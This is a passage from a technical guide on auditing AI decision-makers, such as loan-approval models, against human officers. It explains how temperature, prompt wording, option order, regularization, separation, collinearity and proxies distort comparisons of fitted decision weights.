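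The example of the lenient and strict officers shows why the temperature is no longer a simple divisor. Suppose a model begins either a lenient or a strict line of reasoning, with equal scores for the two, and then answers with the log-odds of the corresponding officer. At a temperature of 1, the weight of x is 1.05. At 0.5, the two lines of reasoning are still equally likely, but the final log-odds double to 4 + 4x and -4 + 4x. The overall approval rate then rises from 0.50 to 0.75 as x goes from 0 to 1, which is a weight of 1.10. Halving the temperature therefore increases the weight by about 4% instead of doubling it. In a real model, the temperature would also change how likely each line of reasoning is, so the result is hard to predict without testing.

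Asking a model for its reasoning can also change the policy itself. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning first, the coefficient on return rose in all four, from 0.311 to 0.608 in Qwen3 8B but only from 0.249 to 0.260 in Gemma 2 9B. Estimated risk aversion rose in two of the models and fell in the other two, which a change of scale alone could not cause.

### Wording and option order

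Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling randomness but not all of the residual variation, because the AI reads the whole application while the auditor's spreadsheet contains only the cues. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected a vacation loan request written in casual English and approved a more formal version. An auditor who codes only the finances would record two identical applications with opposite decisions.

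Wording affects people too, but perhaps less than it affects LLMs. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, Nanyang Technological University's summary of an experiment with people and LLMs, reports that the LLMs were far more consistent than the people on identical scenarios but often reacted more sharply to small changes. Repeating an identical prompt would miss this variation.

The estimates for an AI model also depend on the wording and format of its prompt. Buchanan and Foster tried three versions of their prompt, and the coefficient on return in Qwen3 8B fell from 0.311 to 0.186 between two of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated aversion to risk fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the options appeared in a compact format. An audit therefore has to use the same prompt as the bank will, since the results apply to the model and prompt together.

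The order of the options also affects choices. Buchanan and Foster showed seven models the same pairs of portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, the models always chose it. When the choice involved a trade-off, they picked the same position both times in 14% of pairs. The figure was 42% when the portfolios were about equally attractive.

The order of the options also affects newer models. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had two LLMs compare research ideas and then reversed the order. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89.0% of its verdicts and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. Some of the changes may have been random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), LLM judges were only 86% consistent when they repeated the same comparison at a temperature of 1. Averaging repeated verdicts can reduce this random variation,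 but it can't remove a preference for the first position.

If the order of the options is always the same, a preference for the one listed first only changes the intercept. If the order varies and the auditor doesn't record it, the model behaves like a lenient and a strict officer pooled together. In Qwen3 14B, being listed first added about 1.4 to an option's log-odds. With random ordering, a preference of that size would shrink a weight of 2 to about 1.44. Buchanan and Foster solve this by presenting every choice in both orders, subtracting the log-odds of choosing whichever option is listed first in one order from those in the other, and halving the result. This cancels any constant advantage of the first position.

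### Decisiveness in people and language models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of scale between people and LLMs, using choices between gambles. The study used three pairs of options, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. It framed each pair as gains or as losses, and presented it either as stated probabilities or as a history of past payoffs. The 20 models answered each version of each question ten times at a temperature of 1. The 360 human participants answered six questions each.

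Ge and colleagues then fitted the probability of choosing gamble A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(-β × (U_A - U_B)))

Here U is the utility of a gamble. It depends on a parameter σ for attitude to risk and a parameter γ for how the decider distorts probabilities. The multiplier β, which they call decisiveness, is the inverse of the scale. A β near zero means choosing at random, and a large β means nearly always choosing the gamble with the higher utility. They estimated β separately for gains and losses and kept it between 0.01 and 1,000:

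| Decider | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Histories: gains | Histories: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat (conversational) | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
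| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

When the odds were stated, the estimates of σ and γ for people were 0.87 and 0.79, close to those for most of the models. Taken at face value, the results indicate that people and reasoning models value gambles in much the same way, but that the reasoning models act on those values far more reliably. This difference would resemble the one between the officers and AI A.

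These data alone don't safely show that individual people are less consistent than the models. Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as a single decider, so disagreement between them counts as indecision. The human estimate of 0.01 for losses means that the group split almost evenly however the gambles differed, which could happen even if every individual was perfectly consistent. The models' figures come from asking the same model repeatedly. The human estimates are also imprecise. With stated odds, the 95% interval for gains runs from 7 to 379, which includes the estimates for all four conversational models.

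The choice of equation matters just as much. Ge and colleagues also fitted a standard version with one decisiveness parameter and a separate parameter for aversion to losses. It fitted the human choices about as well, but its estimates of 0.04 for σ and 0.13 for γ would mean that people are extremely averse to risk and badly distort probabilities. Depending on the equation, the same choices can therefore make people look like noisy versions of the models or as if they have very different preferences. Ge and colleagues advise treating the parameters as descriptive summaries, not precise estimates. Their finding that reasoning models are more decisive than conversational ones is more reliable, because they applied the same procedure to both kinds of model.

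### Measuring the scale

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an auditor can read its scores for the permitted answers directly. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did this for mortgage decisions by blocking every token except A for approval and B for denial. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds at a temperature of 1, with no sampling error.

The auditor can then fit an ordinary linear regression to the log-odds, as if they were ratings, and measure the scatter separately from the weights. In Buchanan and Foster's seven open-weight models, return and risk accounted for 89% to 98% of the variance in the log-odds. The remaining variance comes from model behavior that the equation does not describe. It is not random, because the same prompt always produces the same scores.

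When a provider does not reveal these probabilities, the auditor has to repeat each query. Buchanan and Foster sent each pair of portfolios in their main estimates to the OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 times, each time in a new session. If a model approves a case half the time, 20 repeats estimate its log-odds with a standard error of about 0.45, and 80 repeats reduce this to 0.22. Repeats are less informative for clear cases. A model that approves an applicant 99% of the time will usually produce 20 approvals out of 20, which gives only a rough lower limit for the log-odds. Reasoning models need repeated queries even when the probabilities are available, because the probabilities for the final answer depend on the reasoning before it, which varies between runs.

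People should see some cases again after they have had time to forget them, and several officers should decide the same cases. When x is 0, the lenient and strict officers would each repeat 79% of their own decisions but agree with each other on only 21%. An auditor who knew only the pooled approval rate of 50%, and treated all the variation as noise, would expect 50% agreement in both comparisons. If the original decision relied on an interview, the officer needs the same interview record the second time, or the test will count missing information as inconsistency.

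Buchanan and Foster assume that a model's score for an option equals κ × utility, plus a constant that cancels between options. Even exact log-odds don't determine κ, the factor that converts utility into logits. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature T can estimate only κ/T from sampled choices. Knowing T lets the auditor calculate how far each cue moves the scores, but separating a cue's utility from κ still requires choosing a unit of utility.

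Buchanan and Foster count one percentage point of return as one unit of utility. Under this convention, κ is 38 times as large in Gemma 4 31B as in Llama 3.1 8B. Return might add 38 times as much utility in Gemma, or it might add the same utility in both models and Gemma might convert utility into logits at 38 times the rate. Both descriptions imply the same scores. Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and recovered values of 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. The copies differ in how predictably they choose, but no measurement of their scores could show that return adds more utility in one copy than in another.

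## How regularization and sample size change fitted weights

Two deciders with the same policy and the same residual variation can still have different fitted weights, because the estimates also depend on how many decisions the auditor has and how the software fits the model. Audits rarely have equal numbers of decisions from the AI and the people it replaces. A small loan desk might have 300 usable files, while an AI system can decide 30,000 applications in a day.

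### Ridge, lasso and the number of files

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that the software minimizes. Analysts use it because a model with many cues can fit chance patterns in the data, which makes its predictions about new cases worse. The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, so suppose for now that the officers and the AI rate each application on a numerical scale. Ridge regression minimizes

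½ × Σ (rating - prediction)² + (λ/2) × Σ b²

and lasso minimizes

½ × Σ (rating - prediction)² + λ × Σ |b|

In both formulas, the first sum runs over the files and the second over the weights b, usually excluding the intercept. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

Let the cues be uncorrelated, and let the auditor standardize them by subtracting each cue's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the unpenalized estimate of a weight is b̂ and there are n files, moving the weight from b̂ to b adds (n/2) × (b - b̂)² to the first term. With the ridge penalty, the total is smallest where n(b - b̂) + λb = 0, which gives

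ridge weight = b̂ × n / (n + λ)

With the lasso penalty, a positive weight satisfies n(b - b̂) + λ = 0, so lasso subtracts λ/n from b̂ and stops at zero. Negative weights move up towards zero by the same amount. Both results are special cases of a solution in Larsson and Wallin (2025), *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*.

The number of files appears in both formulas, so the same λ has very different effects on a small dataset and a large one. With λ = 100, the officers and the AI would get these weights even if their unpenalized weights were identical:

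| Unpenalized weight | Ridge, 300 officer files | Ridge, 30,000 AI decisions | Lasso, 300 officer files | Lasso, 30,000 AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.997 | 0.667 | 0.997 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.498 | 0.167 | 0.497 |
| 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.299 | 0 | 0.297 |

Ridge keeps 75% of each officer weight and 99.7% of each AI weight, so the AI seems to respond about a third more strongly to every cue. Lasso is more misleading because it deletes the officers' weight of 0.30 but leaves the AI's almost intact, so the AI appears to have started using a cue that the officers ignored. Lasso also changes the ratio of the officers' first weight to their second from two without a penalty to four.

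Logistic models have no such exact formulas, but for moderate weights the ridge result is roughly

ridge weight ≈ b̂ × nw / (nw + λ)

where w is the average of p × (1 - p) over the files and p is the probability of approval. Since w is at most 0.25, a yes-or-no decision counts for no more than a quarter of a file in the linear formula. With λ = 100, ridge would keep about 43% of the officers' weights and 99% of the AI's. The factor w also falls as decisions become more predictable. At approval probabilities of 0.9 it is 0.09, and ridge would keep only about 21% of a weight fitted to 300 files. A penalty therefore shrinks the weights of a decisive decider more than those of an indecisive one with the same number of files.

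### Penalties that the auditor did not choose

An auditor can apply a penalty without knowing it. In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python program, "regularization is applied by default," according to the documentation. The default is a ridge penalty with λ = 1. To turn it off, the auditor has to set the option C, the inverse of λ, to infinity. The development version, 1.10, replaces C with alpha, which equals λ, so the auditor has to set alpha to zero instead. Scikit-learn divides both the prediction errors and the penalty by the number of files. Their relative size is therefore the same as in the formulas above, and the penalty matters less as the number of files grows.

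The default penalty, a λ of 1, barely changes the weights of most cues, even with only 300 applicants, but it can badly distort the weight of a rare one. Suppose six of the officers' 300 applicants have a guarantor, and the officers approve five of those six and half of the other applicants. The AI approves both groups at the same rates, but it has 30,000 applicants, 600 of them with a guarantor. Without a penalty, the weight of a guarantor is 1.61 for both the officers and the AI. With the default penalty, it is 0.82 for the officers and 1.59 for the AI.

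Standardizing the cue first would almost eliminate this difference. Few applicants have a guarantor, so the cue's standard deviation is only 0.14. Dividing the cue by it allows a much smaller weight to represent the same effect, which reduces the penalty. Converted back to the original units, the officers' weight would be about 1.57. The conversion is necessary because a weight per standard deviation depends on the case mix. An unpenalized weight of 1.61 becomes 0.23 per standard deviation if 2% of applicants have a guarantor, and 0.80 if half of them do, as might happen in constructed cases.

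Even when cues are standardized, lasso shrinks the weights of rare yes-or-no cues more than those of common ones. Larsson and Wallin's formulas imply that it subtracts 2λ/n from the weight of a cue that half the applicants have, and about 7λ/n if only 2% have it. They show that dividing such cues by their variance instead makes the shrinkage the same for rare and common cues, but the estimates become less precise. They also fitted lasso to several real datasets twice, once after standardizing the cues and once after dividing each cue by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, the five cues with the largest weights after standardizing all had weights of zero under the other scaling.

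Both analyses used cross-validation, the usual method, to choose λ. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) explain how it works in *Machine Learning*, an article on using these methods in economics. The analyst randomly divides the data into several groups, usually five to ten, and sets one aside. The analyst then fits the model to the rest with many values of λ and checks how well each version predicts the group set aside. After repeating this for every group, the analyst keeps the λ with the smallest average error.

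Cross-validation is a sensible way to choose λ for prediction, but not for comparing weights. If an auditor runs it separately for the officers and the AI, each gets its own λ and therefore its own amount of shrinkage. Using the same λ for both causes the problem shown in the table. For ratings, the auditor could use the same λ/n, for example with a λ of 100 for the officers and 10,000 for the AI, so that ridge keeps 75% of every weight in both models. For yes-or-no decisions, this works only if the officers' and the AI's decisions are about equally predictable.

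### Different cues, equally good predictions

Even with equal samples and equal penalties, an auditor shouldn't assume that the cues lasso keeps are the ones the decider uses. Mullainathan and Spiess showed why with 51,808 homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, predicting the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables. They divided the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate lasso to each. They used the same λ for every group so that differences in tuning could not explain the results.

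Lasso set more than half of the weights to zero in each of the ten groups, but it kept different variables in different groups, with few stable patterns. The predictions were about equally good in all ten groups. Correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, can replace each other in the predictions, so chance differences between the samples can determine which one lasso keeps.

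When variables are highly correlated, the ones lasso selects can change with the sample. In *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026), lasso originally chose one of two gene measurements that had a correlation of 0.978. When the study repeated the selection on resampled data, lasso also chose the other measurement.

Just as lasso can select different variables in each of ten samples from one housing market, it can select different cues in each of ten samples of decisions by one group of loan officers. An auditor might find that lasso gives an applicant's postcode a weight of zero for the officers and a positive weight for the AI, even if the officers relied on postcodes just as much, because lasso may have assigned the effect to a correlated cue such as income. The difference in weights therefore doesn't show that the AI introduced a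 new criterion. The auditor can't identify the cue the officers used from predictive accuracy alone, because a model that uses postcode and one that uses income may predict their decisions equally well.

### When unpenalized weights are too large

Without a penalty, logistic regression produces weights that are too large on average when there are many cues relative to the number of files. The model fits chance patterns, so the decisions look more predictable than they are. In terms of the latent score, overfitting makes the residual variation look smaller, which enlarges every weight.

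Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, calculated the size of this effect. One of their simulations used 4,000 cases and 800 independent cues, or five cases per cue, and about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. The fitted weights centered on 1.499 times the true ones. With ten cases per cue and equally strong effects, the factor was 1.168. Textbooks often describe five or ten cases per cue as reasonably safe.

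An auditor with 300 officer files and 30 cues has ten files per cue. If Sur and Candès's conditions hold, the officers' weights will be about 17% too large. The AI's 30,000 decisions provide 1,000 per cue, so its weights will have almost no inflation, and it will seem less responsive than the officers even if their policies are identical. A model can easily reach 30 coefficients, because every level of a cue beyond the first, every interaction and every separate intercept for an officer adds one.

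The usual significance tests are also unreliable in these conditions. In another simulation with 4,000 cases and 800 cues, the actual standard deviation of the estimates for cues with no effect was about 4.75, while the classical formula gave 2.66. These cues came out significant at the 5% level 10.8% of the time. An auditor who tests every cue for a difference between the officers and the AI could therefore find several differences that do not exist.

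The inflation also grows with the strength of the effects, so a decisive AI will have more inflated weights than an indecisive group of officers, even with the same number of cases and cues. This exaggerates a real difference in scale. The proportions between the weights are more robust, since Sur and Candès found that, on average, the same factor inflates all the weights. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, similarly show that logistic regression can estimate the weights' relative sizes and signs well even when it greatly exaggerates their overall size. Individual proportions can still be imprecise in a small dataset.

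### Decisions without error

Fitted weights can grow without limit when a decider follows a linear rule without error. Suppose an AI refuses every applicant in arrears and approves everyone else. If the log-odds of approval are 5 without arrears and -5 with them, the logistic regression gives each observed decision a probability of 0.993. Log-odds of 10 and -10 raise this to 0.99995. Larger weights always fit better, so no finite estimate is best, and the software stops only because it has a built-in stopping rule.

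Statisticians call this separation. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* credits Albert and Anderson with the exact condition: logistic regression has finite estimates only if no weighted sum of the cues perfectly divides the approvals from the refusals. A single cue can cause separation. If the AI refuses every applicant with a past bankruptcy but is less consistent about everyone else, only the bankruptcy weight diverges.

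Human decisions are noisy and seldom show separation in a large dataset, but an AI's decisions often do, especially at a temperature of zero. In *Need or Reputation* (2026), LLMs decided which kind of academic should get access to resources such as a paywalled article, and GPT chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. *Please Reach Out* (2026) studied when LLMs refer people to mental health professionals. Separation could arise in that study because a model made no referrals for the mildest prompts.

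An auditor may not notice separation, because most software still reports a number for each weight. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* describes such estimates as rather arbitrary, since they depend on settings such as the stopping rule. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends checking for separation by looking for an extremely large standard error on any weight.

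A penalty produces a finite weight, but only the penalty and the number of decisions determine its size. If half of the applicants are in arrears, an AI that refuses all of them and approves the rest would get these weights for arrears, coded as 1 or 0:

| Method | 300 decisions | 30,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no finite value | no finite value |
| Ridge, λ = 100 | -0.6 | -6.3 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | -6.3 | -14.0 |
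| Firth's correction | -11.4 | -20.6 |

The AI follows the same rule in every cell of the table. By choosing the regularization and sample size, an auditor could make it look less responsive than the officers, whose weight is -1, or twenty times as responsive as they are.

### Firth's correction

Firth's correction, in the last row, is a penalty originally designed to reduce the bias of logistic regression in small samples. It multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about the weights. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026) note in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model-Based Regression Standardization* that, when a model has a separate parameter for every kind of applicant, this amounts to adding half an approval and half a refusal to each kind. With 300 decisions, the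 AI's record for applicants in arrears becomes 0.5 approvals and 150.5 refusals, with log-odds of -5.7. The log-odds for the other applicants are 5.7, and the difference gives the weight of -11.4.

The correction is a good choice for the officers' small file, where it reduces the inflation without requiring the auditor to pick a λ. For the AI, it at least guarantees a finite weight. *Bring More Data!* compared the correction with collecting more data until separation disappears, and found collecting more data relatively inefficient. It would not work at all for an AI that never departs from its rule. In the table, however, the AI's corrected weight still grows with the number of decisions. This growth reflects better evidence that the AI's approval probability is close to zero, not harsher treatment of arrears. An interval is more informative than a single figure here because it shows that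 the data place a lower limit on the size of the weight but no clear upper limit.

Firth's correction also pulls predicted probabilities towards 0.5. In Hashibe and colleagues' data on 2,717 operations, it raised the estimated risk of infection for smokers from 1.71% to 2.16%. Re-estimating the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed rate is a simple remedy. An auditor who wants to compare approval probabilities as well as weights should do this for both the AI model and the people it replaces.

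Using the correction for only one decider creates a new mismatch. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) fitted LLM choices with Firth's method and human choices with a model that gave each person a separate baseline. Each is a reasonable way to check for an effect within its group, but an auditor could not compare the sizes of the weights between groups, because separate baselines also enlarge the weights, as they did for the lenient and strict officers.

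### Removing the shrinkage from lasso

Debiased versions of lasso try to correct the weight of a particular cue when there are too many cues for ordinary regression. One of them, double selection, runs lasso twice. The first run selects the other cues that predict the decision, and the second selects those that predict the cue of interest. The auditor then fits an unpenalized regression with the cue of interest and every cue that either run selected. Without the second run, lasso might drop a cue that has only a small effect on decisions but is closely related to the cue of interest.

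*Machine Learning Methods in Economics* (Cameron, 2019) uses double selection to estimate how protection against expropriation relates to income per person across 64 countries, with 24 possible control variables. Ordinary lasso gave protection a weight of 0.27, and double selection gave 0.39. The double-selection standard errors are valid only for the weight on protection, not for the weights on the selected controls. The statistics program Stata includes a version of double selection for logit models.

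This could help an auditor with hundreds of features and one question, such as whether the AI uses postcodes more than the officers did. It assumes that only a few of the other features matter much. It is less suitable for comparing whole policies, and it cannot produce a finite weight for an AI that follows a rule without error. A loan desk with a dozen cues and a few thousand files has little reason to use lasso.

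### Penalizing the difference

A joint model estimates both sets of weights at once and penalizes the difference between them. *Pretraining and the Lasso* (2024) describes the data shared lasso, which treats each decider's weight as a common weight plus a deviation and penalizes both. The joint lasso in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) gives each decider its own weights and adds a penalty on the squared differences between them.

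Unlike two separate lassos, these models share information about each cue between the two deciders, so a cue will not seem to matter only to the AI just because the officers' file was too small for the lasso to keep it. *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) adds that any standard lasso program can fit the data shared version. The usual alternative is to choose one group as the reference and penalize the other groups' deviations from it. The choice of reference is often arbitrary, but in an audit the officers are the natural one.

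The drawback is that the penalty makes the two sets of weights look more alike, which is probably the conclusion the bank hopes for. Suppose a standardized cue has an unpenalized weight of 0.30 in 300 officer ratings and 0.60 in 30,000 AI ratings, and the auditor adds a penalty of 50 times the squared difference between the weights. The estimated difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. Because the AI has a hundred times as many ratings, almost all of the change is in the officers' weight, which rises to 0.37, while the AI's falls by less than 0.001. The estimate of the officers' policy therefore partly reflects the AI's ratings.

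The joint lasso avoids this by dividing each decider's errors by its number of cases, but the penalty still shrinks the difference. A fitted difference of zero therefore shows only that the data were too weak to overcome the penalty. The penalty also handles differences of scale badly. At the loan desk, AI A's weights are four times the officers', and a joint model would count this as a separate deviation for every cue.

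### Giving both deciders the same treatment

An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by having the AI decide the officers' 300 files 100 times, rather than 30,000 different cases once each, and fitting the same model to each run separately. This gives 100 sets of AI weights to compare with the officers' single set. The penalty, the sample size and the cases are the same in every fit, so they cannot cause a systematic difference between the AI's weights and the officers'.

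If the AI has the same approval probability as the officers on every file, and all the decisions are independent, the officers' set is statistically just like the AI's 100 sets. The officers' weight for a given cue then has about a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest of the 101. This holds for ridge, lasso and weights inflated by too many cues, even if the auditor chooses λ by cross-validation, provided the auditor repeats the whole procedure for every set. An officers' weight outside the AI's range is therefore good evidence that the policies differ, although an auditor who tests many cues should expect an occasional false alarm. A weight inside the range is weaker evidence of agreement, because estimates from 300 files vary widely.

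## Correlated cues and the choice of test cases

When two cues rise and fall together in the officers' 300 files, an auditor has trouble telling them apart, and giving the AI the same files does not help. If nearly all applicants with high incomes also have large savings, the auditor has few files from which to tell which of the two the officers care about. The auditor can accept the uncertainty or construct applicants in whom the cues vary separately.

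### How correlation inflates standard errors

Statisticians call a strong correlation between cues collinearity. A regression estimates the weight of income from differences in income between applicants who are alike on the other cues. If income and savings correlate at r, savings account for a share r² of the variance in income, which leaves only 1 - r² for estimating income's own weight. In linear regression, the sampling variance of that weight grows by the variance inflation factor (VIF):

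VIF = 1 / (1 - r²)

Standard errors grow by the square root of the VIF, so a correlation of 0.9 multiplies them by 2.3. The last column shows how many files an auditor would need to match the precision of 300 files with uncorrelated cues:

| Correlation | VIF | Standard errors multiplied by | Files needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 588 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1,579 |
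| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 15,075 |

With more than two cues, r² is the share of a cue's variance that all the other cues account for together. The formula is only approximate in logistic regression, where files with approval probabilities near 0.5 carry more information than the rest.

Collinearity links the errors in the estimated weights, so that an estimate that is too high for income tends to come with one that is too low for savings, but it doesn't bias either weight. Suppose the officers have rated 300 applications, with a residual standard deviation of one rating point. If income and savings correlate at 0.9, the standard error is 0.06 for the sum of their weights and 0.26 for the difference. The auditor can say fairly precisely how much weight the officers give income and savings together, but very little about how they divide it between the two. Combining the two cues into one index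 of financial strength makes the estimate stable, but it would hide an AI's reliance on savings alone.

Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, had this problem with cases taken from hospital records. They asked 97 nurses whether each of 25 patients described on paper was at risk of acute deterioration. Each case had five cues: blood pressure, heart rate, respiration rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The other four cues accounted for 82% of the variance in consciousness, which gives a VIF of 5.6. The standard errors for many nurses were so large that Yang and colleagues left consciousness out when they estimated the weights. They then used a stepwise procedure, which adds or drops cues one at a time, and gave a weight of zero to every cue it did not keep.

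For at least half of the nurses, the fitted model reproduced their judgments almost perfectly. This is probably due more to the small number of cases than to the nurses themselves, because a logistic regression with several cues can often separate 25 judgments without error.

### Different weights, similar scores

Collinearity also allows two deciders with different policies to agree most of the time. Suppose the officers score applicants as 0.8 × income + 0.2 × savings, with both cues standardized, and the AI scores them as 0.2 × income + 0.8 × savings. If the cues correlate at r, the correlation between the two scores is

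(0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)

The correlation between the two deciders' scores is 0.96 when r is 0.9, but only 0.47 when the cues are uncorrelated. If the cues are normally distributed and each decider approves everyone with an above-average score, they disagree on about 9% of applicants in the first case and 34% in the second.

The AI could therefore look like a faithful replacement for the officers until the bank starts advertising to people with high salaries and no savings, such as young doctors. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on income and one below on savings, the officers' score is 0.6 and the AI's is -0.6.

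Many sets of weights near the best one predict almost equally well, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes as a "flat maximum" in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Even with uncorrelated cues, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. In one of Dawes's examples, students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten variables. Linear models of these predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.50 on average. Dawes and a colleague then generated 10,000 models with random weights of the right sign, and these averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60.

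These were predictions of outcomes, whereas an auditor wants to compare policies. But the same arithmetic makes a high correlation between the officers' scores and the AI's weak evidence that their weights are similar. If every pair of cues correlates at r or more, any two scores with positive weights must also correlate at r or more. (The covariance of the scores is at least r times the product of the two sums of weights, and the standard deviation of each score is at most the sum of its weights.) Dawes's random models suggest a benchmark. The auditor can draw thousands of sets of random weights with the same signs as the officers' and calculate how well the resulting scores agree with the officers' scores. If the AI's scores agree no better than those from a typical random set, its weights have little in common with the officers' beyond their signs.

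### Fungible weights

Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, studied how far weights can move without much loss of fit. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the regression accounts for. Only one set of weights gives the highest R², unless one cue is an exact combination of the others. But with three or more cues, an auditor who accepts a slightly lower R² can choose from infinitely many sets of weights that fit equally well. Waller calls these weights fungible, or interchangeable.

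Suppose the officers rate applicants on income, savings and home value, which all correlate with each other at 0.9, and the best-fitting weights are 0.30 each. All the other sets of weights in this table give up 0.01 of R²:

| Income | Savings | Home value | R² | Correlation with the best predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.756 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.746 | 0.993 |
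| 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.746 | 0.993 |
| 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.746 | 0.993 |

Income is by far the most important cue in the second row and almost irrelevant in the last, yet the two rows give nearly the same predictions. If the cues were uncorrelated, the income weight could range only from 0.21 to 0.37 for the same loss of R².

Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink as the auditor collects more files. It matters because the best-fitting weights are correct only if the model is. If the officers also use an interaction that the model leaves out, or treat a cue differently from the way the auditor coded it, their actual weights may fit slightly worse than the best-fitting ones. If the difference could be as much as 0.01 of R², the auditor cannot conclude from weights of 0.55 and 0.04 that one decider uses income and the other does not.

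*Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights* (Waller and Jones) describes how to find the fungible weights that are most and least similar to the fitted ones. *Fungible weights in logistic regression* (Jones, 2013) extends the idea to yes-or-no outcomes and tests it on samples from 64 simulated populations. The strength of the effects determined how far the weights could move, and the correlations between the cues helped determine the directions. The number of cues made little difference.

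The accompanying software, which Jones and Waller document in *Generate Fungible Logistic Regression Weights*, lets the analyst limit the search by setting either the loss of fit or the correlation between the log-odds from the new weights and those from the fitted weights. The second option suits an audit because a difference of scale between the officers and the AI does not affect a correlation.

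### Proxies

When an auditor leaves a cue out of the model, the regression credits part of that cue's influence on the decisions to the remaining cues that correlate with it. In Yang and colleagues' study, some of the nurses' response to a patient's level of consciousness may therefore appear as a response to blood pressure or another vital sign.

In a linear regression of ratings on one standardized cue, with one standardized cue missing, the fitted weight is

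fitted weight = own weight + (weight of the missing cue × r)

where r is the correlation between the two cues. Suppose the officers give savings a weight of 0.6 and home ownership no weight at all, but the spreadsheet records only home ownership. If the two correlate at 0.7, the fitted weight of home ownership is 0.42. With yes-or-no decisions, the missing cue would also add to the residual variation and shrink the weight.

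The borrowed weight depends on the case mix. If the bank opens a branch in a city where many wealthy people rent, the correlation might fall to 0.2, and the fitted weight would fall to 0.12 even though the officers' policy had not changed. An auditor who compares the officers' files from the old branch with the AI's decisions at the new one could mistake the effect of the case mix for a difference in policy.

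The opposite mistake is more serious. Suppose the bank trains an AI on the officers' ratings from the old branch but gives it no information about savings. The AI learns to give home ownership a weight of 0.42, the same weight the auditor estimates for the officers, so the two appear to follow the same policy on files from the old branch. At the new branch, the AI would keep that weight and mark down renters with large savings, whom the officers would have rated highly.

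Comparing the deciders on two different case mixes is a partial test. A weight that reflects the cue itself should stay about the same, while one that reflects a correlated cue should change with the correlation. But case mixes from different branches or years also differ in other ways, such as the staff involved, so a changed weight is only a reason to investigate. A stronger test is to construct cases in which savings and home ownership vary independently and show both cues to both deciders.

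### Factorial designs

A full factorial design contains every combination of the cues' levels. With two yes-or-no cues, high income and arrears, this gives four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. Income then does not predict arrears, so the cues are uncorrelated and the VIF is 1. The researcher also writes the whole application, so no cue can be a proxy for a fact that only the decider sees. A decider may still infer something from a cue, for example by taking a postcode as a sign of wealth.

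Ten cues with two levels each make 1,024 possible cases, and ten cues with three levels make 59,049. An AI can decide all of them, but people can't, so researchers usually give each person a small random selection. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 professionals with hiring experience chose between pairs of invented CVs. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) gave each participant eight choices between hiring systems described by six attributes. Spreading the cases over many people gives good estimates of a group's average weights, but eight choices are too few to estimate six weights for one person.

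### Gemini as a recruiter

Hoffmann and four colleagues at Malt, a European online freelance marketplace, used a factorial design to study how an LLM judges freelancers. They built 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers in France, varying their skills, experience, daily rate, working arrangements, reputation on the platform, work history, education and name. They also wrote 16 project briefs, which all required five years of experience and offered €400 a day. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model in use on the platform, rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 pairs of profile and brief.

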